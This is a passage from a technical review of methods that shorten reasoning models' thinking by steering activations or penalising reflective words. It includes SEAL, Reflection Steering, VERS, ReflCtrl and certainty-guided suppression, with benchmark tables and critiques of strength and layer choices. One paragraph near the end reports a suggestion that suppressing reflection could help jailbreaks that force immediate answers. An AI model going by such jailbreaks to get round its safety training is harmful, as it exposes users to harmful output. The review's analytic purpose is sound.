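In their main test on MATH-500, the unmodified model scored 60.8% and SEAL's vector raised that to 73.4%. The filtered vector, with one further correction, reached 78.4%. The test limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so part of each gain came from more responses finishing. To isolate the filter's effect, they used a limit of 1,024 tokens, under which the unmodified model scored only 18.2%. A score that low mostly reflects how many responses finish in time. At this limit, filtering raised accuracy from 42.6% to 49.6%, while five vectors built from random sets of 36 places averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

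The advantage is probably real but fragile. Zhuang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 8 in 10 using the same 500 test questions. The gain also appears mainly at the strongest setting they tried. Filtering added 1.6 points at half that strength and made no difference at a fifth of it.

The 93.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with a newer measurement. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) took 200 places where Qwen3-1.7B had opened a paragraph with "Wait" and restarted the model from the paragraph break just before. In 96.5% of the continuations, the next paragraph again began with an expression of doubt. The two studies used different models, but the difference in how they labeled paragraphs probably matters more to the discrepancy. Vitenko used only paragraphs that open with "Wait", whereas SEAL's rules, which Zhuang and colleagues followed, also flag paragraphs with a phrase such as "verify" in the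 middle, which can appear there for many reasons.

In SEAL's own tests, opening words also worked better than mid-paragraph phrases. The 1.5B model scored 78.0% on MATH-500 both with opening words as the only rule and with the full rules, using 3,115 and 3,153 tokens respectively. With mid-paragraph phrases as the only rule, it scored 75.6% and used 3,522 tokens. An easy precaution is therefore to use only thoughts that open with a reflective word. Resampling each place a few times is worth adding if the compute is available.

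Prompts can replace keywords, but not reliably. Zhuang and colleagues compared activations with and without an instruction to reflect less, and the resulting vector had almost no effect (61.0% against 60.8%). In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a working vector for Qwen3-30B-A3B from prompts that encouraged reflection and prompts that told the model to commit without revisiting. For Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, they used text patterns instead because those models' thinking responds less to prompts.

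### What else the vector carries

Good labels still leave two kinds of contamination, random noise and real differences between the groups that have nothing to do with reflection.

Noise is a problem because activations have so many dimensions. Suppose an activation has 2,000 numbers, each varying independently from place to place with standard deviation σ. With n places in each group, the two averages differ by chance alone by a vector of length about

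σ · √(2 × 2,000 / n).

With 100 places per group, the noise in the measured vector has length 6.3σ. If the true difference has length 5σ, the cosine between it and the measured vector is about 0.62. With 1,000 places per group, the noise shrinks to 2σ and the cosine rises to 0.93.

Besides collecting more traces, one can reduce the noise by discarding most of the dimensions. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first found a single direction that captures a model's tendency to overthink. They then projected it onto a low-dimensional part of activation space where, as Yue and colleagues describe it, overthinking takes place. In the example above, if 10 dimensions contained all of the true difference, projecting onto them would cut the noise from 6.3σ to 0.45σ and raise the cosine above 0.99. But if the true direction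 lies partly outside the chosen dimensions, the projection removes some of it too.

Huang and colleagues report that distilled DeepSeek-R1 models used 71% fewer tokens in the best case, and that accuracy was maintained or improved on several mathematical benchmarks.

Projection removes noise but keeps any real difference between the groups, such as position in the trace in the two-number example. Zhuang and colleagues also tried to remove traces of the question. They ran only the questions through the model, found the four directions along which the activations varied most, and removed those directions from the vector. This raised accuracy with the filtered vector by 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

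Hu and colleagues went after the activity that all reasoning shares. Their method, Reflection Steering, reads every token in a reflective or non-reflective stretch instead of only the first, takes the difference of averages, and projects it onto the main directions of variation, much as Manifold Steering does. Then comes the new step. They average all the activations from both groups, scale that average to length 1 to get μ, and remove the vector's component along it:

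d′ = d − (μ · d)μ.

μ is meant to represent what reflective and ordinary reasoning have in common, so steering along d′ should leave that shared part unchanged. Hu and colleagues call μ a proxy, and it is a crude one, since a single direction can hardly represent all of general reasoning.

The effect of this step was large. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, they compared versions of the vector:

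| Vector | Thinking tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7% |
| Full method | 20.9% | 70.7% |
| Without removing μ | 43.4% | 67.2% |
| Without the noise projection | 15.8% | 71.2% |

Leaving μ in doubled the number of tokens saved and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, or seven questions. A seven-question difference in one run could be luck, but the difference in tokens is too large for that.

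The contamination had a surprisingly large effect, given that the vector shared only about 3% with μ by Hu and colleagues' measure before they removed the overlap. The likely explanation is that they steer by removing a fraction of each activation's component along the vector. Every activation has a large component along the common average, μ, so even a slight tilt towards μ produces a sizeable edit at every token, whether or not the model is reflecting. The uncorrected vector may have worked partly by curbing reasoning in general.

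Across six combinations of model and benchmark, Reflection Steering saved an average of 16.9% of the thinking tokens, ranging from 6.6% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 to 26.4% for QwQ-32B on the same test. The best-supported result is for Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH-500, where three runs per question gave a saving of 21.8% and a change in accuracy of −0.1 points. Hu and colleagues had used 150 of the 500 problems to build the vector, but the saving on the other 350 was no smaller, at 23.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, the same vector lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over three runs, which is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of four points. The QwQ-32B results deserve less weight because the unmodified model scored only 75.6% on MATH-500, against 91.1% in Chen and colleagues' tests, so something in the set-up probably marked many correct answers as wrong.

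### Reflection or just length?

A vector can shorten a model's thinking without having much to do with reflection. Some researchers deliberately look for a direction that controls length or wordiness instead.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a length direction in the model's activations before it starts reasoning. They applied a linear formula to the activation at the marker that opens the thinking phase to predict how many tokens the thinking would take. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 in several models.

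MATH has five levels of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activation for level 1 problems from the average for each of levels 2 to 5. The four resulting vectors were nearly parallel, with cosines of about 0.99, and the vectors for harder levels were longer. Subtracting the average of these vectors from the model's activations shortened its thinking and generally lowered its accuracy. It also raised the logit of the marker that ends the thinking phase, which made the model more likely to stop thinking.

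These vectors come from comparing hard problems with easy ones, so they may represent difficulty as much as length. If so, subtracting one would make the model treat a problem as easier than it is. That is harmless when the problem is easy, and Sheng and colleagues saved many tokens on level 1 problems and general knowledge questions without losing accuracy. On hard problems, it is likely to cause underthinking.

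Activation-Steered Compression, or ASC, targets wordiness. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) describes the original version, which paired the model's own wordy reasoning on 50 problems with terse, mostly symbolic solutions by GPT-4o. The researchers ran both texts through the model, read the activation at the last token of each, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. This method doesn't require anyone to define or label reflection. But the vector also captures many differences besides length, because the model's own reasoning is in informal English while GPT-4o's solutions are formatted algebra.

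The 2026 version by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues now finds the vector by optimization on 100 pairs instead of taking a difference of averages. The objective contrasts the terse text with the wordy one after correcting for length, and the method limits how far the vector may shift the model's next-token probabilities. They report responses up to 69.4% shorter across five benchmarks, with accuracy maintained.

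Directions that control the length of reasoning seem easy to find. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes one built from a long and a short piece of reasoning about a single problem. It could make the thinking longer or shorter. The survey by Yue and colleagues covers another, based on a signal models use to track their progress through their reasoning.

The share of reflection in a model's thinking helps to tell the two types of vector apart. Yan and colleagues flagged 23.2% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning tokens on GSM8K as reflective, but the original ASC vector shortened the same model's responses there by 67.4%. Even if the keywords missed half of the reflection, part of that saving must have come from elsewhere, presumably from turning sentences into algebra. SEAL's vector saved 29% with the 7B distilled model on GSM8K, which is about what a reflection vector should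 save, since Yan and colleagues flagged 33.0% of the reasoning tokens in that case as reflective.

Reading the steered traces is a more direct check. If ordinary steps have kept their length and there are fewer re-checks, the vector mainly affects reflection. If every step has shrunk, it is a length vector. A length vector may be the better tool for easy problems, but it can also cut the first derivation of the answer, which a reflection vector should leave intact.

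Some methods combine several directions. In *CATS*, Zhang and Wang (2026) divide redundancy into six kinds, compute a vector for each and combine the vectors with adjustable weights. They report that reasoning was 25% shorter on average across three models and five mathematics datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Editing a description of the activation

All these vectors come from comparing examples. VERS, Vitenko's method, instead edits a piece of text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. One turns an activation into an English description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. If the pair works well, running the second model on an edited description shows how the activation would have to change to match the edit.

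Vitenko trained such a pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and then took one trace, a correct solution to a problem from AIME 2025. It contained 35 paragraph breaks followed by a paragraph that opens with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, the first model described the activation. The last paragraph of each description predicts what comes next, for example that the model will wonder if it has miscalculated. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed text predicting that the derivation will continue, and left the rest alone. The second model turned both versions back into activations. With A for this reconstruction,

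δ(i) = A(edited description i) − A(original description i).

Scaling each δ(i) to length 1, averaging all 35 and scaling the result again gives the steering vector.

A single edit partly has the intended effect. At breaks before "Wait", adding one edit's vector once, at low strength, reduced the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%. A random vector of the same length reduced it only to 94.1%. Adding the averaged vector repeatedly at paragraph breaks reduced total tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it reduced tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.1 points. On competition problems, it reduced tokens by 14.1% and accuracy by 7.0 points.

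For comparison, Vitenko built an ordinary difference-of-averages vector from 297 traces. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 20.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while asking the model to be concise cut tokens by 23.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. VERS saves more tokens than either method, but fewer per point of accuracy lost.

The VERS vector also seems to shorten thinking partly by means other than removing doubt. Vitenko tested both vectors on 150 questions, nearly all of them grade-school problems that the model did not always solve, at strengths where each removed about 90% of the doubtful paragraphs. The VERS vector shortened the median thinking by 55% and the ordinary one by 27%. The replacement text may be responsible, since it takes a brisk step towards a total as well as leaving out doubt. Its wording clearly affects the vector, as five paraphrases gave vectors with an average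 cosine similarity of only 0.75.

Building a vector takes only one trace, but training the autoencoder took about 900,000 text positions. The autoencoder also reconstructs activations from reasoning traces much less accurately than those from web text. Vitenko didn't test whether the descriptions are needed. Feeding the second model two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, might give a similar vector.

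The study's most useful finding, which applies to the other methods too, is that redundant and useful doubt have almost the same direction in the activations. In one of the 35 places, the model has just calculated an area of 624 that the problem gives as 288, and it notices the mistake in the next paragraph, which opens with "But". The edit replaces this doubt like any other, so Vitenko looked for a vector that would spare such cases. In 1,000 traces, 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 41% left a right answer as it was. (Most of the rest left a wrong answer wrong.) A vector built only from the redundant doubt had a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 with one built from the useful doubt, and it reduced accuracy about as much as the original vector did.

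The activations contain some information about which checks are useful. A classifier given the activations from just before a doubtful paragraph ranked a useful check above a redundant one 75% of the time. But subtracting average activations mostly recovers what all expressions of doubt have in common, so a vector made this way suppresses useful and redundant checks alike. Sparing the useful ones depends on when and where one applies the vector.

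## Applying the direction: strength, positions and layers

The effect of a steering vector depends on its strength and on the token positions and layers where it is applied. The same strength has a larger effect when applied at every token rather than a few, or in ten layers rather than one, so a strength value means little without the positions and layers.

### What a multiplier means

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, got their highest accuracy at a multiplier of +0.03. (This is a different team from Zhu, Li and colleagues, who tied a logit penalty to the estimated chance of success.) Yan and colleagues used values from −0.96 to +0.48 for their steering method, ReflCtrl. The two papers' numbers can't be compared directly because they don't measure the same thing.

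Yan and colleagues add λd, where d is the average difference between reflective and ordinary steps. At λ = −1 they subtract the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues use another formula,

h′ = h + α⟨h, v⟩v,

where v is again a difference of averages and ⟨h, v⟩ is its dot product with the activation. This multiplies the activation's component along v by 1 + α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A vector twice as long makes the same α four times as strong.

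In the two-number example from the previous section, activations averaged (5, 3) before a re-check and (2, 2) before an ordinary step, so v = (3, 1) and ‖v‖² = 10. An α of −0.05 halves the component along v. It moves (5, 3) to (2.3, 2.1), close to the average before an ordinary step, and moves (2, 2) to (0.8, 1.6). An α of −0.1 removes the component completely. An α of −1 moves (5, 3) to (−49, −15), but if v had length 1, it would only remove the component.

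One advantage of the formula over plain addition is that it changes an activation less if the activation has little of v in it. In the previous section, by contrast, plain subtraction moved (2, 2) all the way to (−1, 1).

The same multiplier can have different effects even within one study. Yan and colleagues built a second vector for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using labels from a judge model instead of keywords. With the keyword vector at λ = −0.48, the model used 3,124 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and scored 84.5%. With the vector from the judge's labels at the same λ, it used 2,765 tokens and scored 82.9%.

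A more portable measure is the size of the push relative to the size of the activation:

r = |λ| · ‖d‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the median length of the activations at the steered layer and positions. If activations typically have length 100 and d has length 8, a λ of −0.5 is a push of 4%. Someone who had first scaled d to length 1 would need λ = −4 for the same push. With the formula of Zhu and colleagues, the push differs from token to token, so one would measure h′ − h directly and take the median.

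Pushes in successive layers also add up in the residual stream, so a 4% push in each of five layers totals roughly 20% by the fifth if the vectors point the same way.

### How the effect grows with strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved how a simplified model behaves as the multiplier grows. They then checked their results on eleven real models, using vectors for traits and topics such as joy, evil and mathematics, but not for reflection.

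The behaviour one steers towards should follow an S-curve, with little change at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. The damage follows a different curve. They measured it by cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

ΔCE ≈ cλ²,

where c is a constant that depends on the model and the vector. There is no term proportional to λ because training has already brought the model to a minimum of its prediction error, where the curve is flat. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. Beyond the steep part of the S-curve, extra strength does more damage and brings little benefit.

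At very large strengths, the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. It rescales its final activation to a standard size before converting it to logits, so once λd is much larger than everything else, only the direction of d affects the logits. The output can degenerate at much lower strengths, as it did in some tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where a dash or a full stop became the most likely next token over a range of intermediate strengths.

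Zhu and colleagues measured such a curve for reflection on MATH-500, sweeping α from −1 to 1 at layer 14 of the 28-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Negative values shortened the responses and mostly preserved accuracy. Positive values lengthened them, and accuracy peaked at +0.03 before falling.

The paper gives the gain at the peak as 12%, but in its main results this model improves only from 84.1% to 87.4%. The model that gains 12 points in those results is Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model.

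For suppression, they chose α on a tenth of the data and averaged five runs on the rest:

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.1 → 83.2 | −22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2 → 27.3 | −15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GPQA-Diamond | 14.0 → 13.8 | −11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 92.7 → 91.2 | −32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.8 → 52.9 | −27% |
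| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.1 → 26.5 | −16% |

These reductions are useful and come with a small but consistent loss of accuracy, but none is close to the "more than 50%" that they say suppression often achieves. The smaller model's GPQA-Diamond results deserve little weight, since 14% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about where steering breaks down. Its vector points from the activations before ordinary steps to those just before the final answer, so it represents having finished reasoning rather than an absence of reflection. Adding the vector shortens the reasoning, while subtracting it makes the reasoning longer. Accuracy changed by only about 1% at multipliers up to 0.4, and fewer than 1% of responses got stuck in loops at multipliers up to 0.5. Length changed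 smoothly up to about 0.8, above which the model kept repeating the same steps.

These thresholds don't apply directly to a reflection vector. Sun and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model and typically solved these grade-school problems in four numbered steps. They also steered five layers at once, so a multiplier of 0.4 adds a total of about twice the average difference between "in the middle" and "about to answer".

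It isn't clear at which tokens they steered. They describe steering only at the token before the answer marker, where no reasoning is left to shorten. But their compute estimate assumes about 3,000 steered tokens per problem, so they probably steered throughout.

The order of the failures is more likely to carry over. Accuracy began to change first, then a few loops appeared, and then the text collapsed. A setting that produces visible loops is therefore probably well past the point where accuracy began to fall.

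### Every token or only step boundaries

ReflCtrl applies the direction only at the boundaries between reasoning steps. Yan and colleagues compared this with steering at every token, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K. Accuracy fell markedly with every-token steering once λ went below −0.2 or above +0.3, but stayed close to the original with step-boundary steering over the whole range they tried.

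Comparing every-token and boundary steering at the same λ is unfair to every-token steering, which applies the push far more often. Yan and colleagues suggest that a 2,000-token trace might have 10 to 20 steps, but their counts for this model come to about 40 steps in a 1,600-token trace, or one boundary every 40 tokens. At λ = −0.2, every-token steering therefore applies a total push of about 8 per step, against 0.96 for boundary steering at its strongest setting. Comparing accuracy at equal length is fairer, and boundary steering was still more accurate throughout, though that comparison covers only one model on one easy benchmark.

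The vector comes from activations at the start of a step and describes the difference between two kinds of opening, so it may not correspond to anything useful in the middle of a calculation. Every altered activation also stays in the context, where later tokens attend to it, so the disturbances accumulate.

Yan and colleagues are inconsistent about which token to steer, so anyone reimplementing the method will need to check which one to use. In their formula, it is the first token after the blank line, but in their overview diagram, it is the blank line itself. The model predicts "Wait" from the activation at the blank line, so steering the next token is too late to prevent that "Wait", though it could still affect how the step continues and whether later steps are re-checks. The blank line is the more natural place to start, with a vector computed from that same position.

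These are the main results for boundary steering, averaged over ten runs. Each cell gives the change in reasoning tokens, then the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | GSM8K, λ = −0.48 | GSM8K, λ = −0.96 | MATH-500, λ = −0.48 | MATH-500, λ = −0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −35.3%, −0.6 | −48.5%, −1.8 | −21.9%, −1.5 | −31.6%, −3.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −33.1%, 0.0 | −43.2%, −0.1 | −23.5%, −1.3 | −32.2%, −2.2 |
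| QwQ-32B | −21.9%, 0.0 | −32.4%, −0.1 | −14.1%, −0.5 | −20.9%, −0.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a saving of up to 43.2% with accuracy preserved, comes from the 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the same setting produced a smaller saving and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. That drop is too large to be noise, at about eight times the standard error implied by the spread between runs. QwQ-32B's drop of 0.3 points could be noise.

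The second half of the strength range saves fewer tokens than the first and loses more accuracy. On MATH-500, going from 0 to −0.48 cut the Llama model's token use by 21.9% and its accuracy by 1.5 points. Going on to −0.96 saved another 9.7% of the original length but lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 points, more than three times the loss per token saved.

In two cases, increasing the strength from −0.48 to −0.96 reduced QwQ-32B's token savings. They fell from 14.8% to 11.4% on high-school computer science questions and from 15.7% to 13.7% on formal logic. Accuracy didn't suffer.

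Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models need less of their reflection. Within the distilled Qwen family, the strongest setting lowered the GSM8K score by 1.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.9 at 7 billion and 0.1 at 14 billion. The trend is plausible, but GSM8K is so easy for the largest of these models that reflection has few mistakes to fix. Outside mathematics, the Llama model lost 6.4 points on professional accounting and 7.7 on computer science, while the two larger models stayed within a point of their original scores on both. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, all three models saved 20–24% with no clear loss.

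Much of what boundary steering removes isn't reflection. In the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the strongest setting cut steps with a reflective keyword from 492 tokens to 120 and all other steps from 997 to 660, so nearly half of the saved tokens came from steps without such a keyword. At the weaker setting of −0.48, the share was about 41%. Some of this will be reflection that the keywords missed, but the vector probably also makes ordinary steps shorter or fewer, and more so as the strength increases.

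Yan and colleagues also tested whether a steered model saves tokens by giving up on hard problems. They sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often the unsteered Llama model solved them. At λ = −0.96, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on easy problems, 6.8 on medium ones and 0.2 on hard ones, while length fell by 33%, 26% and 20%. In percentage terms, the model shortened its output least on the hard problems. But the 0.2-point drop may understate the loss there, because the unsteered model would probably score higher in a fresh run on problems selected for its low scores. The sorting by Fan and colleagues has the same limitation.

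### How long to keep steering

No study seems to have varied how long reflection steering stays on during the thinking phase. Wang and colleagues tried five window lengths for their logit penalty, but the steering methods either run to the end of the thinking or stop at a point set in advance.

The closest evidence concerns other behaviours. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) started steering at the last token of the prompt and stopped after one token, after five, or not at all. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting an answer. Steering for one to five tokens often gave much of the effect of steering throughout and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Steering for longer increased control modestly but did more harm.

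A short push can be made stronger to compensate. Suppose one replaces a push of strength λ at several positions with a single push of strength β at position j. Zhu and Zhu show that, within a single attention head, the closest match is approximately

β = λ · Σ a(i) / a(j),

where a(i) is the weight that attention gives to position i and the sum runs over the positions in the original set. With ten positions of equal weight, the single push needs ten times the strength. This matches the attention output, not necessarily the behaviour, so they still chose their strengths by experiment.

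Applying the direction once, early in the output, would probably work less well for suppressing reflection than it does for refusal. Once a model has written "Sorry", the rest of the refusal follows from that word, but a reasoning model can start re-checking at every blank line, perhaps dozens of times in a trace.

Some evidence points the other way. In the answer-formatting tests, steering at the end of the prompt still influenced how the model wrote its answer after a full solution to a MATH-500 problem. Ding and colleagues found that one "wait" makes others more likely, so preventing the early ones might have lasting effects. A small experiment could settle this by steering at the first 5, 10 or 20 blank lines, or at all of them, and comparing the results at equal length.

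For saving tokens, it would be more useful to vary when steering starts. As with a logit penalty, the natural point is after the model has stated an answer. (Some methods use the model's confidence to decide when to intervene.)

### Which layers to steer

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced how the decision to write "wait" develops from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits to the activation at an earlier layer, to see which words that activation favours. They found three successive stages:

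| Stage | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, layers | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, layers | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | 8–15 | 11–22 | "detailed", "concise" |
| Semantic pivot | 16–21 | 23–27 | "but", "however", "so", "therefore" |
| Overt behaviour | 22–27 | 28–35 | "wait", "hmm" |

For the first stage, each layer's steering vector was the average difference between its activations on 200 GSM8K problems with a request for detailed reasoning and with a request for concise reasoning. Subtracting these vectors in the latent-control layers shifted probability from words like "but" to words like "so" a few layers later, and made "wait" less likely at the end. The same happened with "hmm" in place of "wait", and on medical questions.

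Steering the latent-control layers changed the length of the thinking strongly and almost linearly. Other groups of layers worked less well. Adding neighbouring layers to the group or using too large a multiplier made the model's language more likely to collapse.

Du and colleagues take this as evidence that these layers have a special role in setting how long the model thinks. The steering results support that, but the collapse may simply come from steering too strongly, since adding layers at a fixed multiplier also increases the total strength. Comparing groups of different widths at the same total strength would separate the two explanations. Their vector also represents a general preference for long or short reasoning, so the best layers for a narrower reflection vector could differ.

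Zhu and colleagues tried each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in turn and also found that the middle of the network worked best, with layer 14 giving the highest accuracy. Changing early layers had little effect, probably because later processing weakens the change, and changing late layers often made results worse. This test used a positive multiplier, which adds reflection, so it isn't direct evidence about suppression.

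Yan and colleagues also got the best accuracy by leaving out the first six and last six layers, which means steering 20 of the 32 layers in the Llama model. They steer the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components separately, and steering both shortened the reasoning more than steering either alone. At λ = −1, the model wrote 830 tokens per problem on GSM8K with both, 925 with the feed-forward outputs alone and 1,161 with the attention outputs alone.

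The only reliable way to choose a layer is to try steering there and measure the effect. How clearly a layer separates reflective from ordinary activations is a poor guide. Zhu and colleagues found the clearest separation in the last layers, where steering worked poorly. By then the model has practically chosen the word "wait", so the activations differ sharply, but steering changes the word without changing what led to it.

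### Is suppressing easier than inducing?

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, report that suppressing reflection is considerably easier than inducing it. They gave two small non-reasoning models grade-school problems, each followed by a flawed solution and then a single word or marker. After "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer 36.0% of the time and Gemma3-4B 58.7%. After "Answer", which prompts for an immediate result, the rates were 3.7% and 15.7%. After a neutral end-of-text marker, they were 32.8% and 25.2%.

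They then computed vectors between these conditions and added them once, in one layer, at the position of the final word. Pushing towards reflection raised accuracy, and pushing away from it lowered accuracy by a larger amount.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the test itself, because almost any disturbance can lower accuracy but only a helpful one can raise it. The starting points also matter. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy had nearly twice as far to fall as to rise between the conditions compared, though on Gemma3-4B the distances were about equal.

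Increasing reflection changes the length of a reasoning model's output more than suppressing it does, the reverse of the asymmetry in accuracy. In the ReflCtrl tests on GSM8K, a λ of −0.48 shortened the Llama model's reasoning by 35%, while +0.48 lengthened it by 124%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the changes were −33% and +185%. Lotfi and colleagues found the same with logits, where adding 3 had a far larger effect than subtracting 3. Making a reasoning model reflect more is easy but rarely improves accuracy much. The Llama model's extra 2,000 tokens per problem raised its accuracy by 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH-500.

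Chang and colleagues also warn that suppressing reflection disables a model's error checking. They suggest that this could help attackers, since some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work by forcing an immediate response, but they didn't test any jailbreaks.

The evidence for the warning about errors is stronger. When the text already contained a mistake, models that had to answer immediately almost always repeated it. This problem may not show up on an ordinary benchmark, because a good model makes few mistakes on easy problems. A vector that lowers the GSM8K score by 0.1 points could do much more harm on tasks where early errors are common.

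### A calibration routine

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, and then searching below it for the most effective setting within a fixed limit on damage. For a reflection vector, this could work as follows:

1. Record the length of the activations at the blank lines of a few dozen traces, layer by layer, and express all strengths relative to it.
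2. Steer at blank lines only. Try single layers or small blocks between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network, all at the same total push, and keep the one that shortens the thinking most without odd text.
3. Double the strength until the text breaks down on some problems. This gives the upper limit.
4. Test zero and three or four strengths below half of that limit, measuring total length, the number of re-checks and the length of ordinary steps. Choose the point where further strength stops saving much.
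5. Run the chosen setting on new problems with known answers, including hard ones, and on solutions with a planted error. Compare it with a random vector of the same size, to see how much of the change comes from the direction.

The half in step 4 is a rule of thumb, chosen because accuracy can start to fall well before the text breaks down, as Sun and colleagues found.

Setting the strength too high causes faults in the output, and the mildest are easy to miss. The model starts to leave calculations out of its steps or states an answer it hasn't derived. Responses stop getting shorter as the strength increases, or get longer again, as they did with QwQ-32B. The model then repeats sentences, and more responses hit the length limit, which can make the average length look normal while many answers are missing. Words from other languages, runs of punctuation and near-identical text for different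 questions mean that the vector has begun to override the prompt.

If any of these problems appear, it is usually better to steer fewer tokens or layers before reducing the strength. If the vector still causes problems when it is applied only at blank lines in a single middle layer, and at a strength that barely changes the length of the thinking, it probably contains something other than reflection.

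## Suppressing reflection only when the model is confident

A fixed setting suppresses reflection equally on every problem, although some problems need much more reflection than others. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (February 2026) reports that a large fraction of reflective steps are repeated and often trivial rechecks. According to *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), most thinking models spend more than 1,300 thinking tokens on simple queries, but they also do much better on complex problems than models that answer directly. The rates for OLMo-3 also implied that a "wait" is more likely to follow a real error on hard problems. A fixed penalty therefore either leaves waste on easy problems or removes needed checks from hard ones. The cyclic penalty proposed by Fan and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it depends only on the token count.

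Conditional methods decide whether to intervene based on a measurement taken while the model runs. A measurement that takes little compute and separates useful checks from useless ones is hard to find. Kou and colleagues tried the model's certainty about the tokens it had just written, without success. Later methods use other signals, such as the model's certainty about the answer or the probability of "wait".

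### Certainty about the answer

Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, presented a method called CGRS at the AAAI conference in 2026. (They are a different team from the Huang, Chen and colleagues who developed Manifold Steering.) At every paragraph break in the thinking phase, CGRS does the following:

1. It appends a prompt for the final answer to a copy of the reasoning and lets the model write a tentative answer there. The main reasoning never contains this text.
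2. It computes the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token of the tentative answer. Entropy is zero if the model is sure of the token, and ln 2, or 0.69, if it is evenly split between two.
3. It turns the average entropy H into a certainty score, C = 1 − H / ln|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. It converts the score into a suppression probability, p = max(0, (C − δ) / (1 − δ)), with the threshold δ set to 0.9.

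Until the next break, the software has a probability p of blocking "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "hmm" together at each token.

In the pen example, suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, so ln|V| is 11.9. After the second paragraph, the model is almost sure that the answer is 14. If the average entropy is then 0.02, C is 0.998 and p is 0.98, so the software will almost certainly block the "Wait" that would have opened the third paragraph.

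The formula can give a high confidence score even when the model is uncertain. Suppose that after the first paragraph the model is evenly split between answering 14 and 36. The tentative answer has three tokens, two digits and a closing bracket, and only the first digit is uncertain. The average entropy is 0.69 / 3 = 0.23, which gives C = 0.98 and p = 0.81, so CGRS would block reflection about four times out of five. This happens because the formula divides by ln|V|, the entropy of an even choice among all 150,000 tokens, so any realistic uncertainty lowers C only slightly. With a threshold of 0.99, CGRS would not block reflection in this case.

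Huang and colleagues illustrate CGRS with a trace in which it activates at a certainty score of 0.926. Their formula gives a p of only 0.26 at that score. The redundant "Wait a second" in the unmodified trace comes later, after the model has simplified a fraction and stated the answer, when its certainty was presumably higher.

They tested seven models with three runs per problem. Each cell gives accuracy in percent without and with CGRS, then the change in length:

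| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.2 → 52.2 (−29%) | 91.3 → 87.6 (−51%) | 36.2 → 32.8 (−46%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7 → 47.8 (−20%) | 85.7 → 84.7 (−20%) | 39.2 → 39.6 (−11%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 → 56.7 (−31%) | 92.7 → 91.3 (−44%) | 53.5 → 55.2 (−36%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 → 61.1 (−26%) | 92.9 → 93.3 (−31%) | 57.7 → 59.8 (−31%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.9 → 70.0 (−23%) | 94.1 → 94.5 (−29%) | 64.0 → 65.2 (−20%) |
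| Qwen3-32B | 67.8 → 65.6 (−26%) | 93.9 → 93.1 (−33%) | 71.4 → 64.0 (−36%) |
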